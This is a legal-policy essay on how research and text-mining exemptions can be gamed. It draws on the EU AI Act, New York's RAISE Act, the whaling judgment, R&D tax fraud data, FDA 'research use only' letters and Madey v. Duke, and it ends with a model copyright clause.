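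The EU AI Act's research-only exemption ends when someone uses the model for another purpose. The pre-market exemption ends when a provider first supplies the system or model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and the Act expressly includes supply free of charge. A system also loses the pre-market exemption when a company starts using it for its intended purpose in its own business. Parliament approved simplifications to the Act in June 2026 that kept its main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Kluwer Copyright Blog still quoted the "sole purpose" wording in September.

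Open release by a university is harder to classify. Publishing a model's weights so that other scientists can study them may not be a commercial activity, and recital 109 excludes people who develop or use models for scientific research from the duties on general-purpose models. But a company that builds the published model into a product can't rely on the university's research purpose, and it becomes responsible for its own system when it puts that system on the market. This rule is stricter than copyright law, under which a company may owe nothing if the model contains no copies.

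### Research previews and experimental models

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", and two months later an estimated 100 million people were using it. The AI Act wasn't yet law, but under its current wording such a release would almost certainly count as placing the product on the market, because a company would be supplying it to the public in the course of business. The "sole purpose" exemption wouldn't apply, since people used ChatGPT to write emails and do homework.

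A preview is often a real test, because the company watches what users do and changes the model. But this is testing in real-world conditions, which the pre-market exemption doesn't cover. A preview has a much better claim to the research label if only selected researchers can use it, under terms that restrict them to studying it. Even then, the developer must actually intend it for research, and the label no longer fits if the researchers' employers start using the model for ordinary work.

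In a dispute over voluntary commitments, Google used the label "experimental" to defend releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google released the model under that label on 25 March 2025 and within days offered it to all users of its Gemini app. Critics said that releasing it without a model card broke promises Google had made to governments, including at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google told TechCrunch that experimental releases put a model out in a limited way to gather feedback, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short model card in mid-April. When sixty British parliamentarians complained in August, Google answered that it was fulfilling its commitments.

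Part of Google's explanation is reasonable, because an early version may change within weeks and its documentation would soon be out of date. But a release open to every user of a popular app isn't limited in a way that matters to safety. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack gets the same help from an experimental model as from a finished one. If the testing was complete by the release date, Google could easily have published a summary of it that day. A promise to document models on "release" would be harder to evade if it applied from the day outsiders could use them, whatever the developer called the version.

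### New York's RAISE Act

New York took another approach in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which requires the largest AI developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities, but only to the extent that they were engaging in academic research. The exemption depended on the activity, so a university couldn't rely on its status to exempt a commercial chatbot.

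The bill also had a rule, with no counterpart in copyright law, for models that change hands. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, the recipient became the responsible developer from then on. A company therefore couldn't avoid a developer's duties by having a university train a model under the academic exemption and then buying it.

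The rule looks easy to avoid, though. A university could keep a right to use the model for teaching, or grant the company an exclusive licence instead of selling the model. The company could then say that it had neither trained the model nor acquired all the rights to it. A rule that applied to whoever controls the model's commercial use would be harder to avoid. The gap may matter little for now, because the bill covered only developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and few universities spend close to that without a company's help.

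Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's AI safety law more closely. Those amendments changed the definition of a covered developer, so the transfer rule may no longer apply as originally written.

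## How have courts and regulators in other fields tested research claims?

Nobody appears to have caught a firm training a model merely to excuse its copying, but governments have decades of experience with doubtful claims that an activity is research, in whaling, tax, drugs and patents. The most developed test comes from a whaling case, in which the judges compared a programme's activities with what its research required and declined to look for the government's real motive.

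### Whaling in the Antarctic

The 1946 whaling convention lets a member government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and whaling under a valid permit is exempt from the convention's other rules. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which the convention set up, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected but later withdrew its objection. It began a research programme called JARPA in the first season after the moratorium took effect for Japan. JARPA killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales in 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, began in 2005 with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpback whales. Sales of the meat helped to pay for the research.

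Australia sued Japan in 2010, calling its whale research program, JARPA II, a guise for commercial whaling. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (International Court of Justice, 2014), the judges ruled for Australia by twelve votes to four and ordered Japan to revoke the program's permits.

The Court considered the two parts of the treaty's phrase separately. It accepted that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research, since scientific staff were systematically collecting and analysing data. It declined to define research and rejected Australia's four proposed criteria, including peer review, because they mostly described what one expert considered good science. The harder question was whether Japan was killing the whales "for purposes of" the research, which the Court decided by assessing whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

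The Court's decision didn't depend on Japan's motives. Governments often pursue several goals with one policy, and the Court thought that an official's wish to preserve the whaling industry wouldn't disqualify a real research programme. But that wish couldn't justify killing more whales than the research required, because the research aims alone had to justify the programme. The treaty allowed Japan to sell the meat, but Japan couldn't kill extra whales to raise money.

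A judge can take a practical approach to mixed purposes by ignoring any purpose other than research and asking how much of the activity the research still explains. The Court also expected Japan to supply that explanation, since Japan had issued the permits.

Japan gave little justification for its lethal methods. The Court did not object to killing whales as such, since both sides agreed that scientists can't examine the stomach contents of a living whale. But when a judge asked how Japan had studied the alternatives before setting its targets, Japan cited two documents. One was a one-page summary of a 1997 disagreement among the Commission's scientists. The other was an unpublished paper from 2007, two years after JARPA II began, which discussed the earlier programme and described lethal methods as more desirable because they could recover the cost of the research.

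The sample sizes were harder to defend. The minke target had roughly doubled from 400, although the two programmes had much the same subjects and methods. Japan had started the second programme before the Commission's scientists finished reviewing the first. Its targets also depended heavily on statistical choices that it rarely explained. The researchers allowed six years to detect a certain decline in the minke pregnancy rate, which required 663 whales a year. Allowing twelve years would have required only 87 a year. They chose twelve years for fin and humpback whales, although the programme was supposed to model competition among all three species. In court, Japan gave one reason for the six-year period, withdrew it and gave another, and its own expert witness called the period "arbitrary".

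Japan calculated that it needed at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to detect a particular change in the age at which they mature, but it planned to take 50 of each. The samples were therefore too small for some of the research that was supposed to justify the larger minke catch.

Japan then took far fewer whales than it had planned. It reached its target of 850 minke whales a year only in the first season, and caught 103 in 2012–13. It took no humpbacks and only 18 fin whales in seven seasons, partly because its main ship couldn't haul the larger ones aboard. Protesters' sabotage may explain some of the shortfall. But Japan never revised its aims or targets, and it told the Court that smaller catches could still produce useful results. That made it harder to believe that the research had needed 850 minke whales a year.

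JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales by the time of the judgment. Japan could cite two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of the whales and were unrelated to the programme's aims.

There was also direct evidence of another motive. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat, which people prize as sashimi. If the Court had been testing Japan's intentions, this might have been the most important evidence in the case. The Court used it more narrowly, to reject Japan's argument that its choice of species distinguished its research from commercial whaling.

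### The dissents, and what Japan did next

Abraham (2014), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham*, argued that "for purposes of" refers to a person's actual aims, which an objective test of a study's design can't establish. In his view, research can be badly designed and still be research, and a series of doubts about Japan's methods didn't prove that its science was a pretence. He would have ruled against Japan only if its methods were manifestly unsuitable for its aims or its samples were manifestly excessive. He also gave weight to Japan's expert, who had independently calculated that the research would need around 900 minke whales.

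Abraham is right that incompetence and pretence can look alike from outside, and a court that adopted the majority's test could punish a scientist for poor statistics. But his alternative would be very hard to satisfy when the defendant holds nearly all the evidence about its own reasons. The majority's approach is also fairer than it might seem, because the Court asked only whether Japan's choices were reasonable and left Japan free to choose its research questions.

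Yusuf (2014), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*, found it paradoxical to call a programme scientific research and then say that it wasn't for purposes of scientific research. Considering the programme's scale mostly resolves the paradox. If a biologist needs ten whales and kills a thousand, the research is real, but it doesn't explain the other 990 deaths. Similarly, a firm can train a real model on a few of the books it copied without having copied the rest for training.

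Bennouna (2014), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Bennouna*, complained that the majority never decided whether the whaling was commercial. The majority thought it didn't have to, because it read the bans as covering all whaling outside the research exemption except aboriginal subsistence whaling. Publishers would benefit from similar reasoning. Once an exemption fails, they don't need to prove what the copier really wanted, because copying without permission or an exception is infringement.

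In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Owada*, Owada (2014) would have presumed that Japan acted in good faith unless Australia had conclusive evidence against it, and left the Commission's Scientific Committee to judge the design of the research. His argument has some force for whaling, where a committee of specialists was already due to review the programme. Text mining has no such committee, so if judges refused to examine the design of an AI project, nobody else would.

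The judgment didn't end Japan's research whaling. Völkerrechtsblog (2015) reported a year later that Japan was whaling again, and suggested that Owada's dissent helped explain why the ruling hadn't persuaded the Japanese authorities. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season, but returned the following season with a new research plan and a target of 333 minke whales a year. In October 2015 it also excluded disputes about living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. In 2019 Japan left the convention, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

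The new target of 333 whales was about 60% lower than the old one and no longer included fin or humpback whales, though it was still more than three times the catch of 2012–13. A test of reasonable design can make people reduce an activity to something they can defend. But it gives them no reason to drop the research label, and a government or company with good advisers can come back with a better plan.

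The whaling test would work well against the e-book firm, since training a small genre classifier doesn't justify keeping a million books for years. The publishers could make this argument even without evidence of why the firm trained the model. Most real AI developers would pass the test, because a large language model can plausibly use a million books.

But the convention required Japan to submit its research plan in advance, so the Court could check the programme against Japan's own figures. Companies that rely on the text-mining exceptions file no such plan. After a complaint, the e-book firm could claim a more ambitious aim that requires a million books, and a court that refused to judge the value of research aims would have trouble rejecting that claim. The best evidence against the firm would then be the small size of the model it trained.

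Whaling and copying books for training also cause harm at different points. Once researchers have killed a whale for good reasons, selling the meat does the whale no further harm. With books, the harm comes later, when people read the copies instead of buying the books. If a developer needed a million books to train a model, the whaling test would justify the copies, but it shouldn't also allow ten thousand employees to read them. A court would have to treat the reading as a separate use, as Japanese copyright law already does.

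### Research spending and tax relief

Tax authorities have the best figures on false research claims because companies must report their research spending to get tax relief. China's corporate tax rate is 15% instead of the usual 25% for companies that qualify as high-tech. To qualify, a company must, among other things, spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development. After a 2008 reform, that minimum was 3%, 4% or 6%, and it was higher for companies with lower sales.

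Suppose a company has sales of 300 million yuan, taxable profits of 30 million and research spending of 8.4 million. To qualify for the tax break, it must spend at least 3% of sales, or 9 million, on research. If it reports 600,000 yuan of office costs as research and meets the other conditions, its tax bill falls by 3 million.

In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used tax records to check whether an unusual number of firms reported research spending just above the threshold for a tax cut. They then examined whether other administrative costs fell at the same point, as they would if firms had only relabelled those costs as research. Using a model of firms' choices, they estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending. Their earlier summary (2017) also described some of the reported research spending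 as administrative spending. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, one of the economists, told The Duke Chronicle that firms were "gaming the system a little bit" (*Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds*, 2018).

That is a fair description, since about three quarters of the reported spending was real research by this estimate. Only part of the reported increase was relabelling, so the tax cut did encourage some research.

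Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), checks a random sample of claims for research and development (R&D) tax credits. *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026), a post on the economics blog haskelecon, reproduces some of the findings. Error and fraud accounted for 16.7% of the value of claims in 2020–21, or more than £1 billion, and about half of all claims broke the rules in some way. *HMRC gets tougher on R&D claims*, from East Midlands Business Link, gives error and fraud rates of 24.4% for the scheme for small and medium-sized companies and 3.6% for the other scheme, which larger companies mainly used.

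The overall rate rose to 17.6% (£1.34 billion) in 2021–22, then fell to 9.9% (£759 million) in 2022–23, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). For 2024–25, HMRC estimated a rate of 5.9%, or £481 million out of £8.2 billion, according to BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims*. This last estimate is probably less reliable, because HMRC published it less than four months after the year ended, before it could have audited a full sample of claims. Despite the lower estimate, the state auditor qualified its opinion on HMRC's accounts, partly because of error and fraud in research relief, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC accounts 2024-25*.

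These figures combine fraud with honest mistakes, so they don't show how many companies lied. haskelecon points to work by the tax campaigner Dan Neidle on research credits claimed for footballers' wages, but many errors are presumably more ordinary, such as a software company treating routine maintenance as research. The large difference between the two schemes may reflect small companies' weaker accounting as well as greater dishonesty.

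Bloomberg Tax attributes the fall to tighter rules and more compliance work, which suggests that misuse can be reduced. HMRC could see the problem because it chose claims at random. Copyright owners see only the copying they discover, so even a complete record of their lawsuits wouldn't show what share of research or training claims were false.

Chen and colleagues could also compare thousands of companies' accounts around a known threshold. Nobody collects similar information about text mining, and a company that copies books under Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive doesn't have to tell anyone. If a copyright law set a fixed minimum, such as a certain share of computing time, the Chinese experience suggests that some firms would train just enough to exceed it.

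Relabelling office costs as research is the tax equivalent of a false label. The nearest equivalent of token training is a company doing a little extra research only to reach the threshold for tax relief. That may count as a success in tax law, because the government offers the relief to get companies to do research they would otherwise skip. Authors, however, don't give up control over copying so that someone can train a model nobody will use. The tax figures are therefore informative about how often people use false labels, but much less so about nominal uses.

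### Products sold "for research use only"

In American drug law, a seller's label saying that a product is for research may carry very little weight. Whether a substance is legally a drug depends largely on its intended use, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines as the objective intent of the people responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from what they say about the product and how they sell it.

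Since the success of new weight-loss medicines, websites have been selling similar substances to the public with labels such as "for research use only". The law firm Kelley Drye's *FDA Turns Up the Heat on GLP 1 Dupes*, which covers one group of warning letters, says that five companies had sold injectable products this way, including versions of semaglutide and tirzepatide and some newer, experimental compounds. The FDA concluded from their websites that they were selling unapproved drugs to consumers. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA issues warning letters to five unapproved GLP-1 websites*, the FDA rejected the research label in a footnote to each letter.

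The FDA sent more such letters in 2026. In *Wholesale Peptide* (2026), a warning letter from June, it acknowledged that the seller's labels read "RESEARCH USE ONLY" and "not for human consumption", but said the rest of the labelling, including the website, established that the products were drugs for human use. For *Gram Peptides* (2026), the agency investigated by reviewing a website between January and March. It also reviewed the seller's website before sending the August letter, *Royal Peptides LLC* (2026).

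This is an easy way to test a label, because a seller who wants ordinary customers has to tell them what the product does. A seller's customers are also evidence of its purpose. A chemical supplier that sells to university laboratories is plausibly selling for research, but it is hard to imagine what research most private buyers of injectable weight-loss products are doing. Having a few real laboratories as customers wouldn't change how the seller intends the other buyers to use the product.

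A warning letter states the FDA's view and isn't a court judgment. The FDA invites recipients to send evidence that they haven't broken the law. Still, these cases look fairly easy to judge, because the sellers' own advertising contradicts their labels.

The same approach could work against someone who labels a dataset "research only" and then advertises it to companies for use in commercial products. Digital Content Next partly makes this argument when it complains that Common Crawl markets its archive to for-profit developers, but this is weaker proof of a false label because Common Crawl openly says it serves them. When a company copies material for internal use, there may be no advertising to examine. The e-book firm's library serves only its employees, and outsiders rarely see how the firm describes it to them.

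American drug law also limits how far a company's intention can be inferred from what its customers do. Under FDA rules since 2021, a company's knowledge that doctors prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use is not enough on its own to show that the company intends that use. A similar limit would help researchers who publish a dataset and later learn that companies train on it, since they may not have collected the data for that commercial use. Evidence that they had promoted the use or arranged it beforehand would be a much stronger sign of intention than knowledge alone.

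### Madey v. Duke

A strict purpose test can also rule out people who are doing genuine research. The physicist John Madey directed a laser laboratory at Duke University and owned patents on some of the technology in its equipment. Duke removed him as director and he resigned, but the university kept using the equipment, and he sued for patent infringement. The trial court accepted Duke's defence of experimental use, an old judge-made exception. In 2002 the appeals court for American patent cases reversed that part of the decision in *Madey v. Duke Univ.*, an opinion by Judge Gajarsa, and sent the case back.

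Mondaq's *Is the experimental use defense dead* recounts that the trial court had relied on Duke's non-profit status. The appeals court told it to consider instead whether Duke had used the inventions "solely for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity", or for strictly philosophical inquiry. The experimental use defence did not cover anything that furthered Duke's legitimate business, whether or not it made money. That business included research, which educates students and helps a university attract staff and grants.

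This meant that the more central research was to an institution, the less likely the institution was to qualify for a research defence. In an article titled *Madey v. Duke University*, Cai concluded that the court had practically eliminated the defence for academic research. Saunders (2003) argued in the Yale Law Journal that it was wrong to treat university research as driven by a business interest in competing for prestige, students and grants.

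Saunders seems right about the result, but the appeals court had reason to be wary of relying on non-profit status. Universities run hospitals, license inventions and start companies, so their status alone is weak evidence of what a particular use is for. The problem in Madey was that the court defined a university's business so broadly that doing research counted against the university.

American patent law treats some commercial research more generously. A separate statutory exemption covers uses of patented inventions "solely" for purposes reasonably related to producing information for drug regulators. In Merck v. Integra (2005), the Supreme Court held that the exemption can protect early laboratory work on a possible drug, even if the company never submits the results. A drug company seeking approval for a product can therefore have a better defence than a university doing basic research.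 Both tests contain the word "solely" and differ mainly in how courts define the permitted purpose, so the word itself doesn't explain why Duke's defence failed.

The difference between Madey and the whaling judgment matters for Britain's text-mining exception and the research exemption in the EU's AI Act, which both use the words "sole purpose". Suppose a university trains a model to study protein folding and hopes the work will attract grants and better students. A judge who reasoned as in Madey might treat these hopes as a second purpose and refuse the exemption. Under the whaling judgment's approach, they wouldn't matter as long as the protein research alone justified everything the university did.

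The risk is probably smaller in copyright and AI law than it was in patent law. The experimental-use defence had no statutory text protecting scientists, whereas the EU's Copyright Directive and AI Act expressly mention scientific research. The Directive also names universities among the bodies that may rely on its research exception, so a court would find it hard to rule that a university loses it because research is its business.

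## How can a purpose test be written to resist gaming?

The e-book firm does badly under most of the laws in this table, usually because of what its staff did with the books. In variant A the firm bought or subscribed to them, in B it took them from a shadow library, and in C it paid a non-profit to collect them.

| | EU general exception (Article 4) | EU research exception (Article 3) | Japan (Article 30-4) | United States (fair use) |
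|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "For the purposes of" mining; no "sole" | Mining for scientific research; no "sole" | No purpose of enjoying the work; on the official guidance, one such purpose ends the exemption | No required purpose; purpose and character form one factor of four |
| Who qualifies | Anyone | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone | Anyone |
| Source of copies | Lawful access, and no opt-out by the owner | Lawful access; opt-outs have no effect | No condition, but knowing use of pirate sites counts against the copier | Piracy can count against the copier; judges disagree about how much |
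| Later use | New copies need their own justification | The same, and no transfer to companies | Exploiting a copy for enjoyment counts as a new reproduction | One judge assessed each use separately, another looked to the ultimate purpose |
| Retention | As long as mining requires | As long as research and checking require | As far as the exempt purpose requires | No fixed period |
| Burden of proof | Mostly on the copier | Mostly on the copier; in Germany the owner must prove that a company captured the research body | Untested in AI cases | On the copier |
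| Variant A | Library probably fails | Firm doesn't qualify | Probably fails | Library probably fails |
| Variant B | Fails | Firm doesn't qualify | Fails if staff read the books; training alone may pass | Library probably fails; training alone may depend on the judge |
| Variant C | Firm's reading copies fail | Non-profit may qualify; firm's copies don't | Firm probably fails | Non-profit may have a defence; firm probably doesn't |

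In most of these cases, publishers can win by proving that people read the files, without proving why the firm trained its model. Singapore and Britain have gone further and written limits on later use into their exemptions.

### Two statutes that limit later use

Singapore's exemption is open to companies as well as universities. Section 243 of its Copyright Act 2021 covers "computational data analysis", which includes extracting information from a work and using the work as an example to improve a computer program. The Act's illustration is training a program to recognise images. According to the Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026), the Act sets no express limit on the purpose of the analysis. The e-book firm's genre classifier would therefore qualify, even if the firm cared little about it.

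The firm would not meet the conditions in section 244, which LawPlayer's *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis* reproduces. The copier must make the copy to analyse the work or prepare it for analysis, and must not use it "for any other purpose". The copier may supply it to others only to verify the results or for collaborative research related to the analysis.

Britain's exemption, section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, restricts the purpose of the analysis much more tightly. Someone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis "for the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose", and must acknowledge the source where practicable. Using the copy for any other purpose or transferring it to anyone else without the owner's agreement infringes copyright.

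That last rule blocks an argument the firm might make in Japan, that an employee who merely reads a file hasn't exploited the work. Section 29A treats reading the file as a use for another purpose, so publishers don't have to find a new copy on the employee's tablet.

Publishers would have a longer argument to make in Singapore than in Britain. The Singapore Academy of Law notes that breaking a condition of the exemption isn't a legal wrong in itself, so the copyright owner must still point to an act that copyright controls, such as making a copy. Section 244 treats storing a copy as making one, so a firm that keeps the books for staff to read would probably lose the exemption for the stored files.

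The British rule also burdens honest researchers, because it has no exception for sending copies to a reviewer. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* tells researchers that they can normally publish their code and findings, such as word frequencies, but must never share the texts they copied. Another team that wants to check the results has to get access to the works and rebuild the collection. Singapore's exception for verification seems better, and it would do little for someone who wants a reading library.

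### Sole, main or any purpose

If a law accepts any exempt purpose, as the wording of Article 4 seems to, honest users can easily qualify. But nominal uses also pass this first step, so the drafter needs another safeguard against gaming.

If the exempt purpose had to be the main one, a court would need to measure how much of the activity served each purpose, and there is no obvious unit for comparing a training run with an employee's afternoon of reading. If the court counted computing time, the e-book firm could run its classifier every night to make the exempt purpose look like the main one. If it counted staff hours, a laboratory with an automated training system might appear to do very little research.

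The word "sole" rules out mixed purposes, but its effect depends on what it applies to, which in section 29A is the reason for the analysis. The law firm Bristows' *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023) says that "commercial" can include indirect advantages, and Sheffield's guidance excludes mining for any purpose that is directly or indirectly profit-making. A chemist whose studentship comes partly from a drug company therefore can't be confident of qualifying. Duke University lost its patent defence on similar reasoning, because research furthered its business.

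Singapore gets most of the benefit of "sole" by restricting how the copy is used. A company may hope to make money from its analysis, but it can't also give the files to its staff as a library. This is probably the better model for a general exemption, because a publisher can prove a second use of a file more easily than a second motive. The Singapore Academy of Law doesn't think the restriction overrides an agreement in which the owner permits other uses, so a university whose subscription lets its staff keep and read articles wouldn't lose that right by mining them.

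### Design instead of motive

Tests of motive can hurt honest people as well as help dishonest ones. Suppose a researcher with no commercial plans mines a collection, and a company later wants the results. Section 29A doesn't restrict commercial use of the results, but the exemption would probably not apply if the researcher already intended to commercialise them when mining. Bristows calls this a grey area and says how to demonstrate the original purpose "is anyone's guess", though it thinks a judge would want fairly compelling evidence.

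The Singapore Academy of Law reads "purpose" in section 244 objectively, so the copier's private intentions matter much less. A drafter could be more specific by borrowing the whaling test, which requires the scale of the activity to be reasonable for its stated aims.

Researchers often don't know in advance how much data they need, and a judge could mistake an ambitious experiment for an excuse for copying. The test is tolerable only if it requires the copier's choices to be reasonable rather than the best available. Even then, judges will need expert evidence on questions such as how many books a language model can use, which may be expensive for a small laboratory.

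### Who may copy, and who may receive copies

Limiting an exemption to universities stops companies from claiming it directly, but gives them a reason to claim it through a university. It also excludes independent scholars and start-ups. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance told the British government that section 29A should remain open to everyone and cover public-private partnerships.

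Limits on who may receive the copies target the same arrangement more directly. In Singapore, the non-profit in variant C could analyse the books but couldn't send them to the firm to read. But the restriction also causes trouble for ordinary businesses. The Singapore Academy of Law describes a company that has lawful access to some works but lacks the skill to analyse them, so it hires a machine-learning consultancy. If the company sends the consultancy copies, it may break the condition on supply. If the consultancy works on the company's own servers, the company has given access but arguably supplied nothing.

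The Academy recommends a new exception for copies supplied to someone who performs the analysis on the copier's behalf. That would solve the problem, but the proposed wording doesn't require the recipient to delete the copies after the job. The e-book firm could offer to act as the non-profit's contractor, receive a million books for an analysis that takes a week, and keep them. Adding a duty to delete would prevent this and wouldn't burden a real contractor much.

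"Collaborative research" has the same weakness. Singapore's Act doesn't define it, and the Academy suggests that ordinary commercial development may qualify when a client chooses the data and reviews the results. That reading helps small companies, but almost any customer could claim to be a collaborator.

### Lawful sources

A lawful-access condition defeats variant B without any inquiry into purpose. The harder drafting problem is people who unknowingly use pirated copies, such as a developer who found Books3 inside a larger dataset under its false licence.

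Singapore's rule depends on what the copier knew. Someone who copies from an infringing copy keeps the exemption if they didn't know that it infringed. If the copy came from a "flagrantly infringing online location", they must also show that they couldn't reasonably have known what kind of site it was. The exemption also applies where using infringing copies is necessary for a purpose set out in regulations. The knowledge test seems a sensible way to separate people who go directly to a shadow library from people misled by a false licence.

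Contracts make lawful access harder to define. Section 187 of the Singapore Act voids contract terms that exclude or restrict the permitted analysis, but an illustration to section 244 treats a breach of a database's terms of use as unlawful access. The Singapore Academy of Law doubts that the illustration works as written, because a breach of contract isn't normally unlawful and an illustration can't widen a statute. It recommends adding the rule to the section itself.

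Such an amendment could bring back what section 187 abolished. A publisher that can't forbid analysis might instead make access conditional on following its rules about use, then argue that a researcher who mined the articles never had lawful access. The Academy recognises this problem and thinks the answer will depend on the contract as a whole. A clearer rule would disregard any access term that effectively prevents analysis, but still penalise anyone who shares a password or gets round a paywall.

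### Duties that follow a copy or a model

Under section 29A, anyone who sells or hires out an exempt copy, or offers to, is dealing in an infringing copy. If that dealing infringes copyright, the copy counts as infringing for all later purposes, so a buyer can't defend it on the grounds that a university made it under the exemption.

No similar restriction applies to the trained model. In the consultation behind the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the journal publisher RELX asked for guidance stating that anyone who commercialises a model trained under the research exemption must first obtain licences from the owners of the works. Guidance would be a weak way to do this, because section 29A restricts uses of the copy and doesn't mention a model that contains no copies. Parliament would probably have to change the law.

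CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, suggested requiring licences and transparency only when a product enters the market, not during research and development. This would bind companies that never agreed to a non-commercial licence like SHARE's. It would also avoid the weakness of New York's rule on transferred models, which depended on who owned the model.

It would also create a bargaining problem. By the time a university's model proves valuable, nobody can easily remove one publisher's books from it, so each publisher can hold out for a high price. Companies might avoid academic models altogether, including useful ones trained for genuine research. A fee set in advance would reduce this problem, but someone would have to decide the amount.

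British law on models trained abroad is also unsettled. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court accepted that a model could be an infringing copy if it contained or reproduced a work, but found no evidence that Stable Diffusion did. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has asked the Court of Appeal to hold Stability liable. If developers could be liable for importing a model regardless of what it contained, labelling its training as research would give a company selling in Britain much less protection.

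### Records, disclosure and presumptions

Most disclosure rules for AI training help copyright owners find out whether developers used their works. Under the EU's template for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, developers report the types and size of their training data, the main public datasets, and the web crawlers that collected material. They don't have to list individual works. California's disclosure law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets, including whether the datasets contain copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

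Neither rule would expose the e-book firm, because its unreleased classifier isn't a general-purpose or generative model. Even if one did apply, an honest summary wouldn't reveal that employees were reading the training data.

More than 90% of those who answered the question on disclosure in the British consultation wanted developers to disclose their sources. Some proposed a public summary, with details of individual works available to owners who suspect a specific breach. Technology companies objected that one file may contain several works with different owners, and that checking automated lists by hand would drive out start-ups. Hugging Face, which hosts datasets, replied that documentation isn't an undue burden with the right tools, and that well-documented datasets are also the most downloaded, though this may be because popular projects have more people to document them.

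Britain has no such duty yet. The government said in August 2026, on the petition page for Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, that it would look at best practice on disclosure as part of a wider review. The House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) shows that the chair of a parliamentary committee was still asking in October when the review would appear.

Two internal records would be more useful for a purpose test than any public summary. The copier could write down the planned analysis before making the copies, and log who opens them afterward. The written plan would reveal whether the analysis was invented after a complaint, and the log would reveal whether people were using the copies as a reading library. Neither record needs to be public, which addresses much of the concern about trade secrets.

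Some copyright owners want the law to go further and presume that a developer used their works unless it proves otherwise. Biga lists this rebuttable presumption of use among the major barriers to AI development, alongside a duty to obtain a licence for every item. The worry is fair, since a developer with billions of web pages may struggle to prove that a particular poem wasn't in them. The presumption also wouldn't help in the e-book case, because the firm would admit to using the books and dispute only its purpose in using them.

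A presumption about purpose would be narrower. If a firm keeps readable books on a system open to its staff and has no reliable access log, a court could presume that people read them. The firm could rebut this with other evidence, such as proof that only two engineers had passwords. Judge Alsup did something similar when he held the gaps in Anthropic's evidence against it, but with a written rule, copiers would know beforehand which records to keep.

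### What the changes do to the firm's bet

In the earlier calculation, a licence cost 10 million, and a firm that lost paid that price plus a penalty. If P is the penalty and c the cost of a qualifying use, both in millions, a firm that could still buy a licence chooses copying when its chance of success is above

(P + c) / (10 + P).

A firm that has already copied the books compares the cost of the excuse, c, with the whole bill, 10 + P, so the excuse is worthwhile only if its chance of working is above c / (10 + P). The table assumes that publishers always find the library.

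| Penalty (millions) | Cost of a qualifying use (millions) | Chance needed to prefer copying to a licence | Chance needed if the firm has already copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Raising the penalty and making the qualifying use more expensive have similar effects on a firm that can still choose whether to copy, but only the more expensive qualifying use discourages a firm that has already copied from building a pretend model. Someone who wants fewer pretend models in court should therefore prefer to make the qualifying use more expensive.

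A stricter definition won't lead a firm to buy a licence if detection is poor and the penalty is too low to make up for it. If publishers find only half of such libraries and the penalty stays at 5 million, copying with no excuse is already cheaper than a licence, so making the excuse more expensive doesn't help. With a penalty of 20 million, copying with no excuse costs 15 million on average, and the threshold for a firm with the cheap excuse returns to 0.34.

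A statute shouldn't make it harder to qualify by setting a minimum research budget. Chinese companies moved office costs into their research accounts to reach such a threshold, and a minimum would exclude a doctoral student with a laptop. Requiring people to justify the number of copies they make is harder mainly on those who want a great many. A linguist copying 500 novels would only have to show that the project needs 500.

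Penalties also fall on honest people who lose their cases. Suppose a university has a 90% chance of winning and faces the same bills as the firm. Its expected loss is 1.5 million with the lower penalty and 3 million with the higher one. If the project is worth 2 million, the university would abandon it under the higher penalty. A drafter could reduce this risk to honest research by reserving the extra penalty for people who knew they were outside the exemption, much as American law spares some non-profit institutions that reasonably believed their copying was fair.

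### A model clause

The following clause combines the British rule on later use with Singapore's openness to commercial analysis, and adds the whaling test and the two internal records.

> 1. A person with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis, but must first make a dated record of the analysis and of the kinds and number of works it needs.
> 2. The person must show that they make no more copies, and keep them no longer, than is reasonable for that analysis.
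> 3. Nobody may use the copies except to prepare, carry out or check that analysis, or for further analysis that the person records before starting it. Any other use infringes copyright unless the owner agrees to it.
> 4. The person may supply copies only to someone who helps carry out or check the analysis. This section binds recipients, who must delete their copies when they finish.
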